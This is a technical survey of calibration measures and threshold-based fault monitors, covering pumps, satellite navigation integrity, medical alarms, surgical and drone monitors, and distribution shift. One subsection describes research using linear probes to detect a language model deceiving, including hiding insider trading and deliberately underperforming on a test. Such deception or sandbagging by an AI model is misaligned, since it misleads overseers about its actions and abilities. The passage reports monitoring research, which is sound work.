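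When several quantities are uncertain, engineers can divide the acceptable uncertainty among them. For example, a total of 1% allows 0.25% for each of four quantities. The total holds even if the errors are related, provided each 0.25% is a true upper limit. If the real figure is 1% for each, the total could be as high as 4%. Fixed shares are also wasteful, because one quantity may exceed its share while another is well below its own. Engineers can instead combine the uncertainties into a single uncertainty for the safe gap and apply one limit to it, but the component that calculates the gap must then handle distributions correctly.

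Groß and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty from failure probability, which matters for fault trees. In their definition, an uncertainty of 100% means that nobody can tell whether the estimate is wrong, while a failure probability of 100% means that it definitely is. A cautious fault tree can treat the uncertainty as a failure probability. But a maintenance planner who ranked repairs by uncertainty would send mechanics to the components with the least data.

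The right form of the uncertainty value depends on the planner's aim. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of decision-maker. The first wants the best average result, so it needs the probability of every possible state. If it has only a fixed predictor, the best way to use the predictor's probabilities is to act on them as they are, provided they are calibrated in a strong sense. Among all cases given the same predicted distribution, the outcomes must match that distribution.

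The other kind of decision-maker wants a result it can count on with, for example, 95% probability. A set that contains the true state with 95% probability is enough for this. A robot can take the set of places where an obstacle might be and choose the speed with the best worst case within that set. At least 95% of the time, the outcome will be no worse than that worst case. Simeone proves that a well-chosen set works as well as the full distribution for this purpose. The guarantee holds in each situation only if the set has a 95% chance of containing the true state in that situation. Conformal prediction ensures this coverage only on average over situations, so the guarantee may hold less than 95% of the time in a narrow corridor and more often in an open hall.

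### Measures that limit the cost of miscalibration

If an engineer doesn't know in advance which thresholds people will apply to a model's probabilities, it would be useful to have one number that bounds the extra cost at any threshold. With costs scaled so that C_FP + C_FN = 1, a wrong decision adds |q − t| to the expected cost, which is never more than |q − p| because t lies between p and q. Averaged over all cases, the extra cost is therefore at most the expected calibration error (ECE). Rossellini and colleagues show that no other rule based on the same forecasts can beat taking them at face value by more than the ECE. However, the ECE can't be estimated reliably if a model gives many different probabilities.

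Distance from calibration is easier to estimate. It is the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. But a small distance doesn't guarantee good decisions. Take the earlier example in which an event happens in 75% of cases, and the forecast is very slightly below 75% when it happens and very slightly above when it doesn't. The distance from calibration is almost zero, because moving every forecast to exactly 75% would fix it. Yet someone who acts whenever the forecast is at least 75% would act only when the event doesn't happen. If each miss has a loss of 0.25 and each false alarm a loss of 0.75, their average loss is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. Acting only when the forecast is below 75% would reduce the loss to zero.

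Rossellini and colleagues' cutoff calibration error avoids this by looking at ranges of forecasts:

cutoff error = largest value, over all ranges of forecasts, of |Σ (outcome − forecast) for cases in the range| / all cases.

The cutoff error in the example is about 0.19, so it detects the problem. For the hospital, the worst range is 50% to 90%, where the model predicted that 118 patients would return and 100 did. The hospital's cutoff error is therefore 18/500, or 3.6 percentage points, which is also the range of the cumulative line from the earlier check.

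They prove that acting on the forecasts at face value adds at most twice the cutoff error to the loss of the best monotone rule. A monotone rule never switches from acting to not acting as the forecast rises. For the hospital, this bound is 7.2 points. It is loose here, because if the observed frequencies are the true ones, the largest extra loss is 1.6 points, at a limit of 90%.

The statistical guarantee is looser still. With 95% confidence, the estimated cutoff error for n patients is within about 22.4/√n of the true one. That margin is a useless 100 points for 500 patients, and reducing it to five points requires about 200,000. The constants are probably much larger than necessary. Simulating outcomes from the forecasts gives a more practical reference: a calibrated hospital model would have a cutoff error of about two points by chance.

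Rossellini and colleagues also compared the measures in 100 simulated datasets. They fitted a simple model to 500 cases in each and applied a limit of 35%. Extra losses tended to be low when the ECE and the cutoff error were low, but they were only weakly related to distance from calibration, and sometimes almost unrelated.

### Removing the monotone restriction

Comparing only with monotone rules seems reasonable. As Rossellini and colleagues note, nobody would take an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that the restriction weakens the guarantee, because a model can be wrong in ways that a monotone rule can't correct. They give overconfidence as an example, but a monotone rule can correct ordinary overconfidence by moving high forecasts down and low ones up.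 The restriction matters if higher forecasts sometimes go with lower frequencies, which might happen if a network gives its most extreme scores to unfamiliar inputs.

Bairaktari and colleagues start from calibration decision loss, a measure by Hu and Wu that covers every decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1. The loss is the largest amount that someone who trusted the forecasts could have gained, in any of these problems, by consistently replacing some actions with others. A low loss is the strongest guarantee a user could want, but nobody can estimate the loss in general. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives forecasts spread evenly between one third and two thirds, and no forecast ever repeats. With hindsight, one could pick the right action for each forecast. The measured loss is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample, although the true loss is zero. Bairaktari and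 colleagues conclude that no measure can both protect people who take every forecast exactly at face value and approach zero on samples from calibrated models.

Their solution is to change how people use the forecasts. Users first round each forecast to a coarse grid, then act on the rounded number. On a grid of quarters, for example, 0.30 becomes 0.25 with a probability of 80% and 0.50 with a probability of 20%, so the average stays at 0.30. The new measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), adds up the costs of the grid values that fall on the wrong side of a limit, with a small allowance for rounding, and takes the worst limit. It chooses the number of grid steps, m, to balance this cost against the rounding error:

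SCDL = smallest value, over m = 2, 4, 8, …, of max(worst cost with m steps, 1/m).

A user who rounds in the same way loses at most four times the SCDL in any decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1, even without the monotone restriction. The estimation error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, which is close to the best possible, compared with 1/∛n for a binned ECE with the same kind of guarantee. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 100 times as many cases for the new measure and 1,000 times as many for the binned ECE. Engineers may not want a safety mechanism that rounds at random, because it could treat two identical pumps differently. Always rounding down keeps both guarantees, but small changes in the forecasts can then make the measure jump.

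The experiments only partly support the theory. Bairaktari and colleagues repeated the earlier simulation with samples of 1,000 cases. In one setting, the SCDL averaged 0.036 with a standard deviation of 0.006, while the cutoff error averaged 0.068 with a standard deviation of 0.016. They interpreted the SCDL's smaller standard deviation as greater reliability, but it is smaller partly because the SCDL's average is smaller. In a setting where the model fitted worse, the standard deviation was about 17% of the average for the SCDL and 15% for the cutoff error.

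They then reversed the model's forecasts, turning 80% into 20%, so that the best rule was no longer monotone. The cutoff error stopped tracking the users' losses, though it still exceeded them. The SCDL correlated moderately with the losses, and the binned ECE correlated highly. Few people would use a model that ranks cases backwards, so this is an extreme test. The cutoff error seems sufficient for most monitors if a separate check confirms that faults become more common as the score rises.

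### Choosing between models

A different problem arises when engineers compare several models, because the one with the best score may not lead to the cheapest decisions. Suppose two models give 10,000 pumps these probabilities:

| Number of pumps | True fault rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 900 | 2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 80% |

Model A has the lower ECE, 0.14 points against 0.30. It also has the better expected Brier score and expected log loss, another proper score, which averages −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome. Both models rank the pumps in the same order, so a score based on ranking would be the same for both. But with a limit of 1%, model A raises no alarm for the 900 pumps in the middle row. If a miss costs 99 and a false alarm costs 1, model A's decisions cost 2,723 on average, and model B's cost 1,823.

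Schneider and colleagues explain why this happens. They call a score decision-aligned if it puts models in the same order as the average cost of their decisions, for some fixed weighting of the possible limits. The Brier score meets this definition with equal weight on every limit. To see why, take a forecast p for an event that happens. With scaled costs, someone with limit t misses the event if t is above p, at a cost of 1 − t. Adding this up over all limits with a weight of 2 gives

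∫ 2(1 − t) dt from p to 1 = (1 − p)²,

which is the Brier score for that case. The same calculation gives p² if the event doesn't happen.

Equal weighting puts half the weight on limits above 50%, where a false alarm does more harm than a miss, and only 2% on limits below 2%, where the pump monitor operates. Log loss uses the weight 1 / (t(1 − t)), which grows without bound near 0 and 1, so it heavily weights cases where one type of error does almost no harm. Accuracy puts all its weight on a limit of 50%.

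No weighting makes the ECE decision-aligned. The total loss from decisions is a sum over cases, so changing one forecast has the same effect on it whatever the other forecasts are. The effect on the ECE depends on the other cases in the bin. Raising one forecast improves the ECE if the bin's average is too low and worsens it if the average is too high, even if the outcome for that case is the same. Ranking scores also fail, because they compare each case with the others.

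Schneider and colleagues propose choosing the weighting openly. Their default for yes-or-no decisions puts most weight on limits between about 3% and 36%, where a miss is between 1.7 and 29 times as bad as a false alarm. This weighting correctly puts model B ahead for the pumps, although a limit of 1% is outside its main range.

They tested the idea with ten types of model on five standard datasets. For each score, they measured how well its ranking of the models agreed with a ranking by decision costs, using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. These are the median values over 100 repeats:

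| Dataset | Log loss | Brier score | ECE | Error detection | Cost-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Ionosphere | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Mushroom | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 | −0.38 | 0.80 |
| Sonar | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

Error detection measures how well a model's uncertainty separates its right answers from its wrong ones. On the mushroom data, models that separated them better tended to make costlier decisions. The cost-weighted score had an advantage in this test because the limits came from the same weighting that the score uses. The Brier score and log loss also did fairly well everywhere, so their implicit assumptions about costs seem less harmful in practice than the pump example might suggest.

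In a harder test with real electricity prices, a wind farm had to offer power a day ahead and could lose money if it produced more or less than it offered. The median agreement with actual earnings was −0.24 for the ECE, −0.16 for log loss and 0.16 for the cost-weighted scores. The middle 90% of values for one cost-weighted score ran from −0.16 to 0.38, although Schneider and colleagues call the cost-weighted result stable and positive. The test also covered only one month, so it is weak evidence for any of the scores.

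They recommend reporting cost-weighted scores for at least two kinds of decision, alongside the usual scores, and stating the weighting. That suits a model with many possible users. If a monitor has one limit and known costs, engineers can compare candidates directly by estimating the misses and false alarms at that limit for the fault rate they expect in use, multiplying each by its cost, and adding the results. The expected cost per pump is 0.27 for model A and 0.18 for model B.

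## Fault detectors and monitors put to the test

Engineers can count the faults that a pump monitor misses, because pumps fail fairly often. An aircraft that lands by satellite navigation must meet a risk limit so strict that nobody could observe enough failures to check it. The receiver still compares a number with a threshold, but whether its decision is safe depends on what the number means.

### Protection levels and alert limits

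A receiver calculates its position from measured distances to several satellites. These distances contain errors from the satellites' clocks and orbits, the atmosphere and reflected signals. A pilot approaching a runway in cloud can't see how large the resulting position error is, so the receiver also calculates a protection level, a distance that the error should almost never exceed. The alert limit is the largest error that is safe for the operation. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the pilot can't use the system for that approach.

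The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs WAAS, a system that sends corrections and error estimates to aircraft. According to the FAA's *WAAS PAN Report 89*, the WAAS approach service with vertical guidance is available when the horizontal protection level is below 40 metres and the vertical protection level is below 50 metres. A more demanding approach, which lets the pilot descend to 200 feet before seeing the runway, has a vertical alert limit of 35 metres.

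The integrity risk is the probability that the true error stays outside the protection level for longer than a set time limit. The international limit on this risk for precision approaches is two in ten million per approach, according to *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes* by Trilles, Maliet and colleagues. An approach counts as 150 seconds, and the time limit is six seconds.

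Showing by counting, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below this limit would require about 15 million independent approaches without a failure. One receiver running continuously would take 71 years to record that many, and the satellites would change during that time. Adding receivers would help less than expected, because neighbouring receivers use the same satellites through the same atmosphere.

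The standard calculation therefore relies on a model of the errors. For the vertical direction it is

VPL = K × √(Σ sᵢ²σᵢ²),

where VPL is the vertical protection level, σᵢ is the stated standard deviation of the error in the distance to satellite i, and sᵢ is how much a one-metre error in that distance moves the calculated height. The multiplier K comes from the normal distribution. It would be 1.96 for an interval that contains 95% of errors, and it is 5.33 for one that misses only one error in ten million.

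Suppose a receiver uses five satellites:

| Satellite | Effect on height, s | Stated standard deviation, σ | s²σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2 m | 4.00 |
| B | 0.8 | 2 m | 2.56 |
| C | −0.5 | 2 m | 1.00 |
| D | −0.6 | 3 m | 3.24 |
| E | −0.7 | 3 m | 4.41 |

The last column adds up to 15.21, so the standard deviation of the height is 3.9 metres and the protection level is 5.33 × 3.9 = 20.8 metres. This is below 35 metres, so the pilot may continue.

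The result depends heavily on rare errors. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time, but in the other 1% of cases the standard deviation of the height is three times as large. A 95% interval would still contain 94.5% of errors, and most calibration checks would not detect the problem. But the error would exceed 20.8 metres about once in 1,300 cases instead of once in ten million.

Inside GNSS's *Why is bounding GNSS errors under rare or anomalous conditions important* illustrates the same problem with ten million simulated errors drawn from a mixture of ten distributions. Three random samples of 500 errors looked roughly normal, apart from a few large errors that an analyst might have dismissed as outliers. In the full set, errors with a probability below about 1% were clearly more common than a normal distribution with the same standard deviation would predict. The calculation above relies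 on a normal distribution out to 5.33 standard deviations. According to the article, real navigation errors often follow one out to three standard deviations, but usually not beyond.

### Overbounding

Aviation engineers don't try to find the true distribution of the errors. They use a simpler distribution, called an overbound, which must never make large errors look rarer than they are. If X is the true error and O is the overbound, the requirement is that for every distance x ≥ 0,

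P(X > x) ≤ P(O > x) and P(X < −x) ≤ P(O < −x).

An overbound can be badly calibrated and still be safe. If the true errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 metres, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 metres is a valid overbound, although its 50% intervals contain 69% of the errors. The requirement on an overbound is one-sided, like the calibration tests that reject only overconfidence.

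Even if each satellite's error stays within its own bound often enough, the combined error in the receiver can exceed its bound too often. Suppose that two errors are each either +1.9 or −1.9 metres, with equal probability, and that the model gives each a standard deviation of 1 metre. Each error is always inside its 95% interval of ±1.96 metres, but their sum is ±3.8 metres half of the time, outside its 95% interval of ±2.8 metres. Overbounding rules this model out because its condition must hold at every distance. Each error is always more than 1.5 metres in size, but the model gives that a probability of only 13%.

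In 2000, Bruce DeCleene proved that overbounds for separate errors carry over to their sum if the errors are independent and all the distributions are symmetric with a single peak. Real errors are often lopsided. *Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity* (Maliet, Mimouni and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirements of symmetry and a single peak, and multiplies the protection level by a safety factor instead. For the example above, the paper's table gives a factor of 1.08 for five independent sources of error, which raises the protection level to 22.4 metres. With four sources per satellite, or 20 in all, the factor is 1.26 and the protection level is 26.2 metres.

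None of this measures how common the rarest errors are. Engineers usually increase the stated standard deviations until the normal curve covers the recorded errors. In the Inside GNSS simulation, multiplying the standard deviation by four covered the errors down to a probability of about two in a million, and covering them down to one in ten million took a factor of seven. Even that factor may have been too small, because two of the ten million errors were above 100, and a normal distribution with the inflated standard deviation of about 17 would produce an error that large only about three times in a billion. According to the article, real systems typically need less inflation.

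A normal curve also falls so quickly that a distribution with heavier tails will always exceed it somewhere. One solution is to model only the main part of the distribution and assume that the rare errors outside it could be any size. Trilles and colleagues show that this works only if the unmodelled probabilities of all the error sources add up to less than the permitted risk. With ten sources and a permitted risk of one in ten million, each could have an unmodelled probability of at most about one in 100 million. Confirming that by counting would take about 300 million independent measurements per source. They report that engineers therefore rarely use the method and often assume instead that the overbound holds for errors of any size.

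The claim that a protection level fails only once in ten million times rests partly on measurement and partly on assumption. That seems unavoidable at such low probabilities, but engineers should say which part is measured and which is assumed. Knowing what causes the errors can make the assumption more credible in a way that more data of the same kind can't.

### The cost of cautious bounds

If the standard deviations in the example had been twice as large, the protection level would have been 41.6 metres, and the aircraft couldn't have used the approach with the 35-metre limit. Protection levels also get this high in practice. Coordinates' *GNSS Constellation Specific Monthly Analysis Summary March 2026* reports that the vertical protection level of GAGAN, India's augmentation system, occasionally exceeded 50 to 70 metres on a representative day, which limits how aircraft can use it.

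Bounds that follow the errors more closely can recover some of the lost service. In *Principal Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed Error Bounding*, Yan, Zhong and Hsu (2023) fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the errors, then build separate bounds for the middle and the tails. On data from a slightly built-up part of Hong Kong, their method reduced the average vertical protection level by more than 78% compared with an established method based on normal distributions.

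*Jackknife ARAIM* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested such bounds in a worldwide simulation. It placed receivers at 288 locations and calculated protection levels every ten minutes for a day, which gave 41,472 cases. The satellite orbit and clock errors came from three years of real data. The results below are for an alert limit of 35 metres.

| Satellites | Error bounds | Cases with normal operation | Share of the Earth with service at least 95% of the time |
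|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Normal | About 86% | 15% |
| GPS | Non-normal | 95% | 89% |
| GPS and Galileo | Normal | At most 54% | 0% |
| GPS and Galileo | Non-normal | Over 92% | 63% |

With normal bounds, adding the European Galileo satellites made the service worse, although more satellites should give a better position. Galileo's errors had heavy tails, so the normal distributions needed very large standard deviations to cover them. Earlier studies had found that the two systems together could provide this service worldwide. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier studies' hypothetical error models, one of which gave Galileo's orbit and clock errors a standard deviation of only 0.96 metres.

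Even the non-normal bounds are far from sufficient for a service that has to be available almost all the time. With them, service was available at least 99.5% of the time over 8% of the Earth with GPS and 4% with both systems.

In the GPS simulation with normal bounds, the error never exceeded the protection level in 41,472 cases. Even if the cases were independent, that result would rule out only a risk above about seven in 100,000, and the target was about 700 times lower. The simulation is therefore good evidence about availability but much weaker evidence about safety.

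The receiver in this study also has a fault detector. It predicts each satellite's measurement from the others and raises an alarm if the actual measurement differs too much from the prediction. Engineers could have set the alarm limit by counting false alarms, but the permitted rate was only about four in a million, so they calculated the limit from the error model. The protection level must cover any fault too small to trigger the alarm.

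That calculation also uses the probability of a fault, which Yan and colleagues assume is one in 100,000 for each satellite during an approach. If the permitted risk from one satellite is one in 100 million, the bound has to hold in 99.9% of the cases where that satellite has failed. If satellites fail ten times as often as assumed, the risk is ten times what the engineers intended, even if the error model is perfect.

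### Scores that rank faults well

In many other monitors, the best score for finding faults isn't a probability. Wang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems*, studied a monitor for jet engines. A small neural network reads the engine's sensors at every step, and the monitor calls a slower, more expensive language model for a diagnosis when a score passes a threshold. The main tests used CMAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated turbofan engines that run until they fail.

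Wang compared eight scores, including the network's stated uncertainty and an anomaly score, which measures how far the engine's behaviour departs from normal, for example by the size of the network's prediction error. For each score, Wang tried 20 thresholds and plotted the share of critical moments missed against the share of steps on which the monitor called the language model. The area under this curve, where lower is better, was 0.014 for the anomaly score and 0.290 for uncertainty. With the anomaly score, the monitor had to call the language model on 6.2% of steps to miss fewer than 5% of critical moments. With a simple combination of the two scores, it had to do so on 25% of steps, so adding uncertainty in this way made the monitor worse.

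Calibration did provide something that the anomaly score couldn't, which was a limit on misses without counting them. Suppose the uncertainty u is a probability that the moment is critical, and that it is never wrong by more than ε. If the monitor calls the language model whenever u is above θ, then every moment it ignores has a probability of at most θ + ε of being critical. Therefore

P(critical and ignored) ≤ θ + ε.

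The monitor's miss rate is at most (θ + ε)/p, where p is the share of all moments that are critical. If 5% of moments are critical, the threshold θ is 1% and the calibration is perfect (ε = 0), the monitor misses at most 20% of the critical moments.

In practice the limit is weak. The best of Wang's uncertainty methods had an average calibration error of 6.1 percentage points. Wang warns against using this average in the formula, which needs the largest error at any value of u. But the largest error is at least as big as the average, so if 6.1 points is about right, θ + ε is at least 7.1% with a threshold of 1%. If only 5% of moments are critical, the monitor could miss all of them without breaking the limit. The limit also applies only to a threshold on the uncertainty, not to misses by the anomaly score.

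A method that adjusted the threshold while running, using recent anomaly scores and the current uncertainty, missed 3.2% of critical moments while calling the language model on 8.9% of steps. It adapted faster than a method that didn't use the uncertainty. This comparison shows that the uncertainty carried useful information, but not that it had to be calibrated.

A monitor for surgical video gave similar results. Neural networks can outline the instruments in a video from inside the body, but smoke, blur or poor lighting can make the outline wrong while the network's confidence stays high. Pham, Cao and Huynh (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, trained a monitor to recognise such failures from 22 measurements, including the network's confidence, the shape of the outline, how much it had changed since the previous frame, and the quality of the image. An outline counted as a failure if the area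 it shared with the correct outline was less than 75% of the area the two covered together.

The researchers measured how well the monitor separated failures from correct outlines using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct outline. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On video frames they had artificially degraded, the AUROC was 0.946 for the monitor and 0.594 for the entropy of the network's predictions.

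The comparison left out undamaged frames, so the monitor couldn't succeed just by detecting damage. But the comparison combined five levels of damage, and heavily damaged frames fail more often, so a monitor can score well partly by detecting how badly an image is damaged. Even within a single level, the monitor's AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86, while entropy's was never above 0.51.

A high AUROC didn't lead to a usable alarm. With one threshold for all frames, the monitor raised false alarms on 8% of correct outlines at the lowest level of damage and on 40% at the middle level. A threshold set to miss 10% of failures did so overall, but it missed half of the failures at the lowest level and only 5% at the highest. A separate threshold for each level brought the miss rate close to 10% at every level, but increased the false alarm rate on damaged frames from 18% to 34% overall, and from 13%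 to 59% at the lowest level. Separate thresholds also depend on knowing the damage level, which would not be available in real operation.

The 825 undamaged test frames also came from only three videos, so the effective sample size was smaller than 825. When Pham and colleagues allowed for this, the 95% interval for the monitor's AUROC on those frames was 0.69 to 0.99.

Entropy can also be the better score. When the researchers applied the same monitor to SAM2, Meta's general-purpose segmentation network, entropy had an AUROC of 0.988 and the monitor 0.930. SAM2's outputs tended to be uncertain when they were wrong, so the simpler score was enough. For an alarm of this kind, an engineer doesn't need to know what the score means, but does need to compare scores on the network and under the conditions in which the alarm will be used.

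### Trading availability for reliability

Some monitors use a stated standard deviation as their score, so readers may take the threshold literally. In *Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers for Fault-Tolerant FBG Force Sensing*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a force sensor for surgical robots that is small enough to fit on a catheter. It has eight optical channels, which can fail when a fibre breaks. A neural network estimates the force in three directions from the channels that still work, and gives a standard deviation for each estimate.

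The robot compares the largest of the three standard deviations with two thresholds. Below 0.022 newtons it works normally, between 0.022 and 0.044 it gives a warning, and above 0.044 it stops. Sun and colleagues tested this with every possible combination of four failed channels, and counted a reading as reliable if its error was below 0.02 newtons.

| Readings the robot accepts | Share of all readings | Share that are reliable |
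|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | About 88% |
| Standard deviation below 0.044 N | 82% | 92.3% |
| Standard deviation below 0.022 N | 69% | 98.5% |

The stricter threshold makes the accepted readings more reliable, but the robot loses nearly a third of them. The readings between the two thresholds make up 13% of the total, and only about 59% of them are reliable, judging from the table. By the same arithmetic, roughly two-thirds of the readings above the upper threshold are reliable. The lower threshold therefore removes many bad readings, but the upper one doesn't seem to separate bad readings from better ones at all. That conclusion depends on the rounded 88%, so it would be worth checking against the original data.

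These percentages come from counting errors, not from interpreting the standard deviations. If a reading has a standard deviation of 0.022 newtons and its error is normally distributed, there is only a 64% chance that the size of the error along one axis is below 0.02 newtons. An engineer who took the standard deviation at face value might have chosen a much lower threshold to get reliable readings. Choosing the threshold from observed errors avoids having to interpret the standard deviation, but Sun and colleagues note that each new sensor will need its own thresholds.

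They also tried the sensor in a living pig and broke the fibres during the experiment. The robot gave a warning when four channels had failed and stopped when six had. This shows the system reacts to real breaks, but one experiment isn't enough to estimate how often it would miss a dangerous reading.

If the robot also used the standard deviation to decide how hard it could safely press, the value itself would have to be right, or at least not too small.

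### Uncertain flights and unsafe flights

"Uncertainty" can also refer to behaviour. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, studied autonomous drones avoiding obstacles, and called a drone uncertain if its control signals were erratic or contradictory. A drone that keeps turning left and then right in front of a gap is uncertain in this sense, whatever probabilities its software calculates.

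The researchers simulated thousands of flights through difficult arrangements of obstacles. Three of the researchers labelled two sets of flights by hand as certain or uncertain, and as safe or unsafe. In the first set, of 189 flights, 50% of the uncertain flights were unsafe, compared with 74% in the second set, of 542 flights. There was no sign of uncertainty in 36% of the unsafe flights in the first set and 11% of those in the second.

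They then built a detector that uses only the direction the control software tells the drone to point. They trained a neural network to reproduce this signal on ordinary stretches of flight, so it reproduces unusual signals badly. The detector raises an alarm when the average error over four successive time windows passes 0.3, a limit the researchers chose from the errors on ordinary flight. The table compares the same alarms with both kinds of label.

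| Label | Set of flights | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of labelled flights detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | First | 90% | 84% |
| Uncertain | Second | 96% | 93% |
| Unsafe | First | 43% | 52% |
| Unsafe | Second | 74% | 87% |

The detector is good at finding what its designers called uncertainty, but a drone operator cares about collisions. It missed 48% of unsafe flights in the first set and 13% in the second. Its false alarm rate was about 10% in both, so the share of correct alarms was lower in the first set because the miss rate was higher and there were fewer unsafe flights. The first set had only 25 unsafe flights, and many of the flights were repeats of the same 21 scenarios, so the 48% figure is quite imprecise.

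When the detector worked, its first alarm came on average 42 to 50 seconds before the drone was within a metre of an obstacle. That could make it a useful extra warning for a pilot, but not a replacement for a sensor that measures the distance to obstacles.

In this case the meaning of the value mattered before anyone chose a threshold. Tests against the "uncertain" label would have given a diagnostic coverage of 84% to 93%, but the coverage of the actual hazard, which is what a safety engineer needs to know, was 52% to 87%.

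### A sepsis alarm at another hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. Epic, an American health-record software company, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that regularly calculated a sepsis score for each patient. Hospitals could choose the score that triggered an alarm. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model in JAMA Internal Medicine. They examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 2,552, or 7%, involved sepsis.

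With an alarm at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of stays but detected only 843 of the 2,552 cases, missing 67%. About one alarm in eight was correct. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83.

A lower threshold would have found more cases but also flagged many more patients without sepsis. Recalibrating the scores would not have fixed their poor ranking of patients. The hospital needed a better score, and it could learn that only by testing the alarm on its own patients.

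In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. A 2024 study from Michigan by Fahad Kamran and colleagues tested the original model on about 77,000 more hospital stays. The model's AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers also left out predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, the model did no better than chance, so some of its apparent skill had come from records of what the doctors were already doing.

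A test can count an alarm as a success even when it comes too late. An alarm that sounds after a doctor has ordered treatment may be correct, but it doesn't help the patient, so the miss rate for such a monitor should include late alarms.

### Flagging answers from a language model

Developers can also use thresholds to flag the output of language models. One method is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading and writing text. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research used such probes to look for deception by Meta's Llama 3.3 model.

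One probe was trained on simple factual statements, which the model processed under instructions to be either honest or deceptive. The probe was then tested to see if it could detect deception in more realistic situations. In one, the model acted as a stock trader and hid that it had used inside information. In another, the model deliberately did badly on a test.

The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception. At this threshold, the probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses in the test situations. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. The researchers considered the method promising, but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

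The threshold is a position in the ranking of ordinary responses by probe score, so nobody has to interpret the score as a probability. However, the number of ordinary responses affects how precisely the developer knows the false alarm rate. If the threshold is the tenth-highest score among 1,000 ordinary responses, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.7%.

The 1% false alarm rate also applies only to responses like those used to set it. Honest answers about financial regulations might resemble the deceptive trader's answers more than recipes do, and so trigger more false alarms. A company monitoring an assistant for traders should measure the false alarm rate on honest conversations about trading.

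As with the pump alarms, the share of flags that are correct depends on how common the real cases are. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and the probe catches 95% of deceptive responses but also flags about 1% of honest ones, about 9% of the flags will be correct. The developer therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how common deception is to decide how many reviewers to hire and what they should do with a flagged response.

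## Checking again after deployment

A calibration test covers only the cases the analyst collected, and an engineer can tune a threshold only on the faults available at the time. The hospital model's test covered 500 patients. Next year's patients may be older, doctors may treat them differently, or a new computer system may record their blood tests in other units. The old result then no longer applies, even though the model is the same.

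### Three kinds of change

Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes. For example, a hospital may start to admit older patients, while a patient of a given age and health is as likely to return as before. Sometimes only the base rate changes. Pump faults may become rarer, while faulty and healthy pumps look the same as they did. The link between inputs and outcome can also change. If a new type of bearing vibrates less as it wears out, a given level of vibration indicates a worse fault than before.

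Calibration concerns how likely the outcome is for given inputs, while miss and false alarm rates concern how the inputs are distributed for a given outcome. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) uses this difference to work out which of these measures each change in case-mix affects.

| What changes | Calibrated probabilities | Miss and false alarm rates at a fixed limit |
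|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of inputs | Stay right, if they were right for every input | Usually change |
| Only the base rate | Become wrong | Stay the same |
| The link between inputs and outcome | Usually become wrong | Usually change |

As an example of the first row, suppose that 800 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a 10% risk of returning, 200 have a 60% risk, and the model predicts each patient's risk correctly. An alarm for risks above 50% misses 80 of the 200 returns, or 40%, and flags 10% of the patients who don't return. At a second hospital, half the patients have a 10% risk and half have a 60% risk. The model's probabilities are still correct, but the same alarm now misses only 14% of returns and flags 31% of the patients who don't return.

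The condition in that row is strict. The age model from an earlier example assigned older patients a 30% risk because half of them smoked. At a hospital where 80% of older patients smoke, 36% of all older patients would fall ill. The model passed its calibration check, but its 30% figure was an average over one particular mix of smokers and non-smokers.

A change in the mix of conditions can matter just as much for a threshold. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested an object detector on a large set of driving images. The detector found 65% of the 24,650 pedestrians, and also 65% of those in clear daylight, but only 5 of the 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Twenty-two is a small sample, but the true detection rate in such fog is still unlikely to be above 45%. The detector would therefore perform much worse in a foggy valley than its overall rate suggests.

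van Amsterdam also connects the table to medicine. A prognosis usually goes from causes, such as age and cholesterol, to a later outcome. If the mix of patients changes, its calibration should hold. A diagnosis goes from symptoms back to the disease that causes them, so its miss and false alarm rates should hold instead. A monitor that detects a present fault from its symptoms is like a diagnosis. In published validations of 342 models for heart disease, discrimination did vary more for prognosis, but only 16 of the 1,170 validations concerned diagnostic models, so this is weak support.

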